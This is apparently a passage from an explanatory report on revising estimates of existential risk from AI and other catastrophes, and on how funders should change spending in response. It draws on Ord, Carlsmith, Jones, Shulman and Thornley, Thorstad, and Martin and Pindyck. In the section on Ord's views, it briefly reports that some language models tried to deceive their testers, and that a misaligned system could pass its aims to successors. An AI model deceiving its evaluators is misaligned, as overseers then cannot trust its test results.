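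The estimate can change much more when an expected milestone fails to appear than when it arrives. Suppose the advisers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, and thought that AI would reach a certain ability by 2030 in 98 percent of the futures that end in catastrophe and 89 percent of the rest. If AI reaches it by then, their estimate rises to 10.9 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 2 percent. Advisers who raise their estimate a little with each milestone reached, but ignore the ones that are late, will end up with too high a figure.

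### Estimates that include a response

A risk estimate also depends on what the estimator expects people to do about the danger. Some estimates assume no further effort, while others include the effort that governments, companies and funders will probably make. Either kind can be useful, but a reader who mistakes the second for the first may count the same work twice.

Suppose the advisers in the two-world example know from the start that the warning sign would frighten governments into taking precautions, and that the precautions would halve the risk in the high-risk world from 50 percent to 25. Their starting estimate should then be 4.4 percent instead of 5.9. If the sign appears, the estimate rises to 10.6 percent, which already accounts for the precautions. An analyst who then hears about the precautions and halves the risk in the high-risk world again would count them twice, get 5.6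 percent, and wrongly conclude that the sign was hardly worth worrying about.

Safety work may be worth funding even when the risk estimate already accounts for it. Suppose the risk from AI would be 20 percent without a planned safety programme and 10 percent with it, and that the programme has a 60 percent chance of going ahead. The estimate is then 14 percent. Approval lowers the estimate by only 4 percentage points, but a funder deciding whether to pay for the programme should use the 10 points by which it lowers the risk. If everyone had already been certain of approval, the announcement would not have changed the estimate, but the programme would still have lowered the risk by 10 points.

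The foundation's own grants raise the same problem. If its advisers chose 1 in 10 assuming the grants would continue, the foundation can't justify cutting them by saying the risk is only 1 in 10, because the risk would be higher without them.

### Ord's 1 in 6 and later revisions

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already assumes that people will respond to the risks. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that the estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", and that they would have been substantially higher on the assumption of business as usual. Ord compared the situation to Russian roulette, with humanity heading for a game with two bullets in the gun but probably removing one before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers is a risk of 1 in 3, so Ord expected people's efforts to reduce the risk by about 17 percentage points. A government that halves the 1 in 6 because it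 is sure countries will come to cooperate is counting that response twice. The risk would fall below 1 in 6 only if the response were better than Ord expected.

A worse response would raise the risk estimate, even if the technology turned out no more dangerous than expected. Some of the changes Ord described in a February 2024 talk were of this kind. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war and partly because the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had also left the field.

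Ord thought climate risk had gone down. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, and the estimated range for climate sensitivity had narrowed, making extreme warming less likely.

Ord saw no clear direction of change in pandemic risk. Several covid vaccines were ready within a year, faster than the two or more years experts had expected, but health agencies performed worse than Ord had expected. Many specialists had also expected governments to overspend on biodefence for a while after a pandemic, but this did not happen.

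Developments in AI were also mixed. The game-playing systems that worried Ord in 2020 had pursued goals with no information about human values. Language models had been trained on a great deal of text about human values and did not inherently pursue goals. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that most of the old ones were rounded to the nearest factor of 10 and that none of the risks had changed by that much. At that precision, the risk from AI could double without Ord having reason to change his figure, so the lack of a new figure is only weak evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

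Ord's view of AI has continued to develop. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now", noting that new training methods had made language models more like agents again and that some had tried to deceive their testers. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord discussed AI that helps to build its successors. Ord thought the gradual process now under way looked somewhat safer than the sudden one people had once imagined, because humans can watch and correct it. It could still let AI's abilities outpace safety research, and a misaligned system could pass its aims on to the next one. According to Wiblin (2026), who conducted the interview, Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038. These remarks affect different inputs to the 1 in 10 estimate, and some would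 raise it while others would lower it.

### Carlsmith's argument on predictable worry

When a much better AI model comes out, many people become more worried about an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, that much of this worry should have come sooner.

The argument begins with conservation of expected evidence. If an estimate has to equal the average of its possible later values, nobody can consistently think it more than 50 percent likely that their own estimate will double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will grow tenfold. These limits are severe for anyone who starts very low. Carlsmith applied them to a figure of 1 in 5 million for AI risk, which came from Thorstad. Someone who accepts that figure can allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 1 in 500. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous,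 and doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense.)

Carlsmith adds that AI progress is largely predictable. Many people who thought catastrophe unlikely also expected models to get much better, so the arrival of better models was not evidence for anything they had thought improbable.

The next premise is that people find a capable model more frightening when they meet it than when it is described to them. In Carlsmith's example, a person is 80 percent sure that a future model will be "scary smart". They put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, which makes 18 percent overall. But if they met such a model, they would say 50 percent. Had they foreseen this, their estimate would have been 42 percent from the start. The inconsistency could cost them money. They might agree in advance that, if the model turns out to be scary smart, they will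 sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them then, but they will think it worth $50.

Carlsmith can conclude that people should be more worried now only by also assuming that the later reaction is the better one, which is the most doubtful step in the argument. A passenger with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is boarding, but that is no reason to raise the estimate today. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust the later reaction is a judgement call. On AI, Carlsmith tends to trust it because the later self has seen more, and would trust it equally if it were less fearful. Without the assumption that the later reaction is better, the argument shows that two of a person's opinions conflict, but not which one to give up.

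Carlsmith's own estimate had this fault. In 2021, Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. Together these imply a risk of only 7.7 percent if people do build it. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that if machines outdid humans at science and strategy, and soon more than doubled the 5 percent estimate.

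### When growing worry is rational

Some people should expect their worry to grow. Carlsmith gives an example suggested by the researcher Katja Grace. People are in a boat on a river, with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. They will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing one, and their estimate will then rise to 10 percent, although they will still expect to survive.

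Anyone who thinks advanced AI is likely but not certain, and catastrophe unlikely even if it is built, is in a similar position. As it becomes clearer that AI is coming, their estimate of the risk should gradually rise, but no higher than the probability they give to catastrophe if AI is built. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, complete certainty that such AI was coming would have raised the estimate only from 5 percent to 7.7 percent. Anyone who went from 5 percent to 50 percent on the same news would have to be reacting to something else or correcting a mistake.

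*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* explains why people whose estimates rise steadily can be wrong to jump to where the trend is leading, as they are sometimes told to do. Suppose AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody first works out how to make it safe. There is a 60 percent chance that somebody will do so in the next twenty years, with every year equally likely. The risk begins at 40 percent, and after ten years without a solution it is 57 percent. It rises every year without a solution, but in any year a solution could bring it to zero. Jumping straight to the end of the trend would ignore that possibility.

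A reader's reply to the same post suggests that the estimate may instead have already risen too far. Someone who hears one acquaintance after another say they now believe in AI risk may raise their estimate each time, even though all the acquaintances have read the same argument. The estimate should then be lowered. A practical test is to ask people whose estimates keep rising what event would sharply lower their estimate, and how likely they think that event is. If they can't name one, they have probably either reacted too slowly or counted the same evidence repeatedly.

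### Alarms that turned out to be false

Sceptics about AI risk often point out that earlier models did no great harm despite warnings. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* answers them with a story in which a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an untested drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and after further warnings is also fine at 250 and 500. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had claimed only that each dose might be dangerous, and a harmless dose does not refute that.

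The harmless doses are still evidence, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the patient plans ten doses of increasing size. Each has a 5 percent chance of being the first that kills, and there is a 50 percent chance that none of them will. After five harmless doses, the risk from the rest of the course has fallen from 50 percent to 33 percent, but the risk from the next dose has risen from 5 percent to 6.7 percent.

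The higher the probability a theory assigns to a disaster, the more we should doubt the theory when the disaster doesn't happen. Alexander compares two theories about Western arms deliveries to Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, and under the second it has none. If the theories start out equally likely, delivering three new types without a nuclear attack lowers the probability of the first theory only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. If the first theory had put the chance at 90 percent each time, its probability would have fallen to about 0.1 percent.

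Alexander limits the argument to risks that something is pushing up. A drug dose gets larger and a politician gets older, but nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so a pundit who predicts one every time deserves less and less attention. Alexander groups AI with the drug because its abilities keep growing and it would be surprising if they never became dangerous. This is convincing for serious harm in general, but an existential catastrophe also requires safeguards to fail and humanity to be unable to recover. Someone who thinks safeguards are improving as fast as AI's abilities would expect a constant hazard rate, and could reasonably lower their estimate after each harmless release, as they would after a quiet year.

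### Keeping a figure fixed for a time

An estimate that took account of all the news would change almost constantly. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that changing an estimate by one percentage point in most weeks can be rational. The arithmetic supports this for somebody who is learning quickly. If an estimate starts at 10 percent and eventually settles at 0 or 100 percent, the squares of its changes add up, on average, to 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. A one-point change contributes 0.0001, so an estimate that moved only in one-point steps would need about 900 of them on average.

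A funder can't redesign a ten-year programme every week, which is one good reason to hold the risk estimate fixed for a year or so. A fixed estimate also makes projects comparable. If one team applies when the estimate is 10 percent and another when it is 12, the second will seem to do 20 percent more good with identical work. And many changes in an estimate reflect only changes of mood. Under conservation of expected evidence, an estimate of 20 percent has at most a 2 in 3 chance of reaching 30 percent, and from there at most a 7 in 8 chance of returning to 20. Ten such round trips in a row have less than a 0.5 percent chance, so an adviser whose estimate moves like this is almost certainly reacting to noise.

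A fixed figure goes out of date. In a four-year forecasting tournament on almost 500 geopolitical questions, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgement or make rare, large changes. A funder can get most of the benefits of both a fixed figure and frequent revision by letting its forecasters revise a working estimate whenever they like but copying it into budgets only on set dates.

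A risk estimate is especially easy to forget when it is part of a formula. The *Stern Review* (2006), the British government's study of the economics of climate change, held that later generations matter as much as people alive today. It gave less weight to their well-being only because they might never exist. It put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over a century, and remarked that even this seemed high, since humanity would be unlikely to have lasted so long at that rate.

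This small term has a large effect on the results. The *Review* also discounts for the greater wealth of future people, but if climate damage takes a constant share of a growing economy, the growth in damage cancels this second discount and only the 0.1 percent remains. A permanent loss then counts as 1/0.001, or 1,000, times the first year's loss. At 0.18 percent, the constant rate that corresponds to Ord's 1 in 6, it counts as only about 550 times. If the 1 in 6 falls entirely in the next twenty years and the rate then returns to 0.1 percent, the multiple is about 850. A higher risk of extinction therefore reduces the value of preventing lasting climate damage, although it increases the value of preventing extinction.

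An analyst could not simply replace Stern's number with Ord's. Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people would survive, and the survivors could still suffer from a hotter climate. Stern's term also covers only disasters unrelated to climate policy, so the analyst would have to remove the part of Ord's figure that comes from climate change. Otherwise, the analyst would count that part twice, as damage and in the discount rate.

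### Reopening an old calculation

Anyone reopening an old estimate should first check which period it covers. Ord's 1 in 6 covers the hundred years from 2020. If the hazard rate is constant, the risk for the 94 years remaining in 2026 is about 15.7 percent. Applying 1 in 6 to the century from 2026 would add six years at the end that Ord did not consider.

The next step is to break the estimate into its inputs and list the assumptions behind each one. Suppose the foundation's advisers find that their 1 in 10 was the product of three judgements, and that a powerful model has now arrived five years early.

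| Input | Old value | What the old value allowed for | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that advanced AI is built this century | 80% | A model of this ability in five years' time | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is built and nobody makes any further effort | 25% | No particular model or event | 25% |
| Share of that risk that people's efforts will remove | 50% | Growing research budgets and a new safety law | 40% |
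| Risk of catastrophe | 10% | | 13.5% |

The early arrival suggests that advanced AI is easier to build than the advisers had thought, so they raise the first input. They also lower the share of the risk that people's efforts will remove, because safety researchers will have less time. They leave the 25 percent unchanged because they have learned nothing yet about how hard the new model is to control.

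In the same year, the government passed the safety law. The advisers had counted on it when they chose 50 percent, so they made no change. If they had treated the law as new information and raised the share from 40 percent to 55, they would have returned to 10 percent and concluded that the early model made no difference.

Old estimates seldom come with such a clear record. People who know that a law has passed tend to remember having expected it, so minutes and grant applications from the time are a better guide than memory. If these don't show how far the advisers expected the law, the advisers can do the calculation twice, once assuming they fully expected it and once assuming they didn't expect it at all, and report the range.

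They should also separate new evidence from the correction of old mistakes. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in August 2026, explains why a forecaster's estimate rose fivefold in a year from 3.38 percent. The forecaster reviewed the arguments one by one and became more pessimistic about some. One input improved because recent AI incidents had prompted companies and governments to act. Overall, the risk implied by the arguments rose from 37.5 percent to 42.2 percent.

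Most of the increase came from a change in method. A year earlier, the forecaster had cut a result of 37.5 percent more than tenfold, largely out of deference to other people, but now thought this was a mistake. The new estimate is a weighted average, with 40 percent of the weight on the forecaster's own result and 60 percent on the median of superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction), which was 0.88 percent. The new method would have turned the previous year's 37.5 percent into 15.5 percent, so the year's evidence accounts for only about 2 of the 14 points. The choice of weight matters much more, since the new estimate would have been about 9 percent with 80 percent of the weight on the superforecasters.

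A mistake in the old method is worth correcting in full, however much the estimate changes. But if the correction raises the estimate fivefold, a funder should not conclude that the world has become five times more dangerous in a year.

Finally, the advisers should record what they expect next, so that whoever reopens the calculation doesn't have to guess. For each important milestone or response, they can note how likely it seems by a certain date and what their risk estimate will be if it happens and if it doesn't. For example, they might give a 70 percent chance that AI will reach some further ability by the end of 2028, with an estimate of 14.5 percent if it does and 11.2 percent if it doesn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, should equal the current estimate of 13.5 percent. If it doesn't, the advisers can find the inconsistency before the evidence arrives.

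## How much spending should change when the estimate changes

The foundation's advisers have raised their estimate of the risk from AI from 10 percent to 13.5 percent. How much the foundation should change its AI grants depends on what the next dollar would achieve. The right change could be much larger or smaller than a proportional increase of 35 percent, and might even be a cut.

### What the last dollar buys

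A funder should keep adding money to a cause until the last dollar does no more good there than it would elsewhere. A government could instead spend that dollar on other programmes or leave it for taxpayers to spend themselves, and a foundation could put it towards its other grants.

Let x be spending on protection, δ(x) the risk that remains, and L the loss from a catastrophe in dollars. An extra dollar lowers the risk by −δ′(x), so it lowers the expected loss by −δ′(x)L. If a dollar spent elsewhere brings exactly a dollar of benefit, spending should rise until −δ′(x)L = 1. The size of the risk does not appear in this condition, so a higher estimate of the risk justifies more spending only if it also implies that an extra dollar would lower the risk by more.

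The good a project does often rises in proportion to the risk. A project that removes 1 percent of a risk, for example, removes twice as many percentage points when the risk is twice as large. But funders usually pay for the best projects first, so each further dollar does less. Suppose the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to the risk, and halves with every $20 million a year already going into the field. If the risk doubles, spending should then rise by $20 million a year, whether the field was receiving $10 million or $100 million, because that increase brings the good done by an extra dollar back to its previous level. On the same assumptions, a rise in the estimated risk from 10 to 13.5 percent justifies spending about $9 million more a year.

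### Jones's model of national spending

The economist Charles Jones applied this rule to a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper starts from the covid pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

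In the model, people spend a share s of their income on protection and consume the rest. The effectiveness of protection, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on protection rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180 for an average American ($10 million divided by $56,000).

Suppose people with income y raise their spending on protection by 1 percent. This costs them 0.01 × sy. It lowers the risk by 0.01 × ηδ, and since they consume (1 − s)y, that reduction is worth 0.01 × ηδV(1 − s)y. At the best level of spending the cost and the benefit are equal, which gives

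s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Jones first tries deliberately low inputs: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a V of 180. The product is 0.018, so s is about 1.8 percent of income. If the risk doubles to 2 percent, s rises to about 3.5 percent. Spending almost doubles because effectiveness stays at 0.01 in this calculation however much people spend.

The full model drops that assumption. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent without protection and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The table gives the best level of spending in each year of the decade.

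| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk halved to 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk doubled to 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |

Doubling the risk raises optimal spending by a little under half, while halving it cuts optimal spending by nearly half. Halving the risk a second time, to 0.25 percent, would cut spending from 8.3 percent of GDP to about 0.6 percent, because at that level the first dollar barely pays for itself. Below that, optimal spending soon reaches zero. A small revision to the estimate can therefore matter much more near this threshold than far above it.

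Effectiveness has a less regular effect. If a year's GDP removed 25 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, the best spending would fall to about 11 percent. It would also fall, to 12.5 percent, if money worked much better than in the baseline, because a smaller sum would then remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

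These levels look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model recommends this much because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. (For the same reason, the 1.8 percent in the simpler calculation is a share of a single year's income, or 0.18 percent a year over a decade.) Dividing the value of life by ten corrects the error, and the best spending at a 1 percent risk is then zero. The figures in the first three rows would apply to risks ten times higher, so a country should spend 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent, 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent, and 23.2 percent if it is 20 percent.

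Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than the 1 percent Jones assumed. Many experts think it is. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. With the correction, that sum is worth spending if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. These results also depend on how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, which nobody has measured.

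The model is still useful for judging how much spending should change relative to the risk. With the correction, raising the risk estimate from 10 to 13.5 percent, as the foundation's advisers did, would raise the best level of national spending from 15.8 percent of GDP to about 19 percent. Spending would therefore rise by about 20 percent in response to a 35 percent rise in the estimated risk.

### Cut-offs for individual projects

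Governments usually consider protective programmes one at a time rather than setting a total budget for protection first. A programme passes a cost-benefit test if its expected benefits exceed its costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley recommend that the US government use this test for global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Their definition includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

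Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion over a decade. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe happened, an American's chance of dying in it would be at least 5 in 9, so with 330 million Americans the measures would save about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

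Shulman and Thornley's hypothetical example of a programme that fails the test also lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but it costs $1 trillion. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85 percent, using Ord's figures of 10 percent over the century for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The next table shows what happens if the AI figure changes and each programme still removes the same share of the total risk.

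| AI risk over the century | Total risk over the decade | Benefit of each programme | Approved spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | $461 billion | $400 billion |
| 10% | 1.85% | $646 billion | $400 billion |
| 20% | 3.0% | $1,047 billion | $1,400 billion |

Halving the AI estimate doesn't change approved spending, because the cheaper programme still passes. Doubling it multiplies approved spending by 3.5, because the more expensive programme then passes too. If the government could divide the programmes into hundreds of small projects, each revision would change whether a few of them pass, and spending would change more smoothly. The test would then give much the same answer as the rule about the last dollar.

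New estimates hardly affect a programme that easily passes a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than 0.1. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, so the estimated risk could fall by 90 percent without changing the decision. If they are right, the United States should fund these measures regardless of the latest warning signs, which would matter mainly for more expensive projects that rank lower. Their weakest number is the reduction in risk, which they defend as plausible but do not derive from data. At the cautious values, the measures cost more than their benefits are worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

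The result of the test also depends on whose lives are counted. The $1 trillion programme fails when only American lives count, but Shulman and Thornley point out that it would be worth funding if several countries shared the cost.

### Temporary and persistent risk

For a funder who cares about the distant future, a higher risk does not always make it more valuable to remove a fixed share of that risk, unlike in the analysis so far. Thorstad (2022) shows why in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed.

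Suppose every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gains v now, a further v with probability 1 − r, another with probability (1 − r)², and so on. These expected gains sum to v/r. At a risk of 1 in 6, surviving this century is therefore worth six centuries on average.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Multiplying this by the value of survival gives the project's gain:

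fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out of the gain. If r rises from 1/6 to 1/3, a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk prevents twice as many percentage points of risk (3.3 instead of 1.7). But the future it protects is worth half as much (three centuries instead of six), because humanity would probably not last long anyway. The gain is 0.1v in both cases. A project that removes a fixed number of percentage points loses half its value.

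The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is r this century and a much lower q in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, so the project's gain is frv/q, which is proportional to r. If q is 0.1 percent, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 16.7v when r is 1/6 and 33.3v when r is 1/3.

A dangerous period of several centuries gives results in between. This table shows the gain from the same project for dangerous periods of different lengths, calculated with Thorstad's general formula.

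| How long the high risk lasts | Gain if r is 1/6 | Gain if r is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| One century, then 0.1% per century | 16.7v | 33.3v |
| Two centuries, then 0.1% | 13.9v | 22.3v |
| Five centuries, then 0.1% | 8.1v | 6.7v |
| Forever | 0.1v | 0.1v |

When the danger lasts for five centuries, a higher risk makes the project less valuable. Humanity has to survive all five to reach safety, and at a risk of 1/3 per century its chance of doing so is only 13 percent. Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive, but the second will almost certainly die during the year whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

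Thorstad uses these results against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. People who hold that view often think the risk is very high and that this strengthens their case. On the simple model, it does not. If each century would be better than the last, high risk weakens their case, because there is more to lose from an early end.

Their usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase from Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, and the risk will fall sharply once they do. Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument if the dangerous period were short and the later risk very low, but finds little evidence for either. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future worse.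 Hopes that humanity will become wiser or more united are vague, and Thorstad thinks the likely gains are too small. For example, uniting the world's largest countries might make each take risks up to twenty times more seriously, but the argument needs a much bigger change.

Advanced AI might end the dangerous period by giving humanity, or whoever governs it, the means to manage every other risk. *High risk, low reward* leaves aside this argument, the most important one for AI, so Thorstad's doubts are less convincing for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war.

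A funder also doesn't have to be confident that the danger is temporary. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk will drop to 0.1 percent after this century and a 90 percent chance that it will never fall. The project's expected gain is then about 1.8v when r is 1/6 and 3.4v when r is 1/3. Nearly all of that gain comes from the unlikely case in which the risk drops. But the news that doubled r might also make that case less likely. If it cut the chance from 10 percent to 5, the expected gain would stay at about 1.8v. So when a precursor appears, the funder has to judge both how much it raises the estimate and whether it points to temporary or persistent risk.

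An AI model that arrives five years early may be a sign of temporary risk, because it brings a dangerous period closer but may not make the world less safe afterwards. A cheap method of making a deadly virus would be a sign of persistent risk, because nobody could make people forget it. Funders who face persistent risk should favour work with lasting effects. At a risk of 1/3 per century, cutting the risk by a tenth gains 0.1v if the cut applies only to this century and 0.33v if it applies to every century, where v is the value of one century.

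The distinction matters much less to a government that counts only the people alive today. Someone with 40 years left to live loses little from dangers in later centuries. If the risk rose permanently from 1/6 to 1/3 a century, that person's remaining life expectancy would fall only from 38.6 to 36.9 years. Removing a tenth of this year's risk would still be about twice as valuable to them as before. This is why the answer is simpler in the models of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley, which put little or no weight on future generations, than in Thorstad's.

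### When the work becomes less effective

Evidence that raises the estimated risk may also show that protective work achieves less. The early AI model raises the estimate, but it also means that some research the foundation had planned to fund would finish too late to help.

Suppose each dollar now removes a 40 percent smaller share of the risk than before. The risk is 1.35 times as high and each dollar is 0.6 times as effective, so an extra dollar does 0.81 times as much good as it did. If that good still halves with every additional $20 million spent, spending on this kind of work should fall by about $6 million, even though the risk has risen. The foundation might then spend more on work that gives results within a year or two, such as testing models before their release. It needs to judge effectiveness separately for each kind of project, because an average would hide this difference.

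In Jones's model, the best level of spending depends only on the part of the risk that money can remove. If a discovery doubled the risk from 1 percent to 2 percent but nothing could prevent the extra percentage point, the best level of spending would not change. The extreme case is a catastrophe that is already under way and cannot be stopped, though people can seldom be sure of that.

The events that change the estimate can also make work on the risk more effective. Safety researchers who could study only weak systems can learn more from a powerful one, and officials who had ignored a danger may be more willing to act after a near miss. So the foundation should not assume that its grants will achieve less whenever the risk looks worse.

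### When other funders respond first

An extra dollar does less good if other funders have already paid for the best projects. In the earlier example, a doubled risk justifies an extra $20 million for the whole field, from any source. If a government responds to the same warning by adding $15 million, the foundation should add only $5 million. If the government adds $50 million, the foundation should cut its own grants by $30 million and use the money elsewhere.

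Two funders who ignore each other can easily spend too much. If both see the risk double and each adds $20 million, the last dollar in the field will do only half as much good as it could do elsewhere. They could also spend too little if each waits for the other to pay.

The same reasoning applies when a funder leaves a field, as the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear risk. If a field received $40 million a year and lost a funder that provided 45 percent of it, the next dollar would become almost 1.9 times as valuable, on the same assumption about halving, even if the risk had not changed.

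Spending by other funders can reduce the need for some of the foundation's grants and increase the need for others. A new government safety institute might take over the testing the foundation was paying for, but it might also need the research and trained staff that only the foundation supports. Before changing its budget, the foundation should find out which projects the new money will cover.

### Why news about one risk changes the budget for others

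Each calculation so far has considered one budget at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can lead to the wrong decision when several catastrophes are possible and preventing them is expensive. Preventing all of them may not be worth the cost, even if preventing each one on its own would be.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless somebody prevents them, and each would halve people's consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at that date. Well-being at each date is measured as −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. If society prevents neither catastrophe, total well-being is −5. Preventing one raises it to −4.62, but preventing both raises it only to −4.73. People have less left after paying to prevent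 the first catastrophe, so paying to prevent the second reduces their well-being more than the second catastrophe would.

The same example shows how news about one danger can change what people should spend on another, even when nothing about the other has changed. If the first catastrophe were the only one, people would give up at most 33 percent of their consumption to prevent it, so they should not pay the 35 percent it costs. If they then learn of the second and can't prevent it, they will be poorer in future and less able to bear another loss. Preventing the first becomes worth 40 percent, so they should pay the 35 percent. But if they can prevent the second cheaply and do so, preventing the first is again worth only 33 percent, and they should not pay for it.

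The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) describes a similar effect for asteroids. If society removed the threat of a climate catastrophe, it would face less risk overall, so a system for deflecting asteroids would be worth somewhat less.

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which preventing one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while preventing each of two smaller ones costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. A society that could prevent only one should choose the largest, but a society that can choose any combination does best by preventing only the two smaller ones.

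Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to seven real dangers, using rough estimates of how likely and costly each is. Each was worth preventing when considered alone, but only five were when all seven were considered together. Earthquakes and a climate catastrophe were left off the list. When they assumed that people are more averse to large losses, the climate catastrophe joined the list, and bioterrorism and storms dropped out. They call the inputs speculative, so which dangers made the list matters less than how easily the list changed.

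These models describe catastrophes that reduce consumption but don't kill people. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, add deaths and find that avoiding major pandemics is worth more than 10 percent of consumption. The separate risk of economic disasters raises that value, and the risk of pandemics likewise raises the value of avoiding economic disasters.

By contrast, a second danger that might end humanity makes the first extinction risk less worth preventing, because the future that prevention would protect is less likely to happen. The same effect cancelled the gain in Thorstad's model. A government that learns that nuclear war is more likely than it thought may therefore have a stronger reason to prevent other disasters that people would survive, and a weaker reason to prevent other causes of extinction.

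Martin and Pindyck's effect is negligible when all the projects together are small compared with the economy, and the ordinary cost-benefit test then works well. A foundation's grants are that small, but they still affect one another because they share a fixed budget. Suppose the foundation divides its money between AI and pandemics, and in each field the good done by an extra dollar halves with every $20 million spent. If the risk from AI doubles, the foundation should move $10 million from pandemics to AI, even though pandemics are as dangerous as before. The last dollar in each field then does about 1.4 times as much good as it did before the change.

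## When it pays to wait for better information

So far, the government and the foundation have had to decide on the evidence they already had. Often they could instead keep the money and decide after more evidence arrives. Waiting is worthwhile if the new evidence could change how they spend the money and the delay would not make the money much less useful.

The value of information is how much better someone expects a decision to turn out if they get evidence before making it. Option value is the part of this gain that they can get only by keeping a choice open.

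### Choices that nobody can reverse

Economists first developed the idea of option value to study land conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose value people would later understand better. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

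Suppose such a road would bring a net benefit of $10 million in its first decade. After that, it is equally likely to be worth $100 million more than the forest or $80 million less. Building now is worth 10 + (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80) = $20 million on average.

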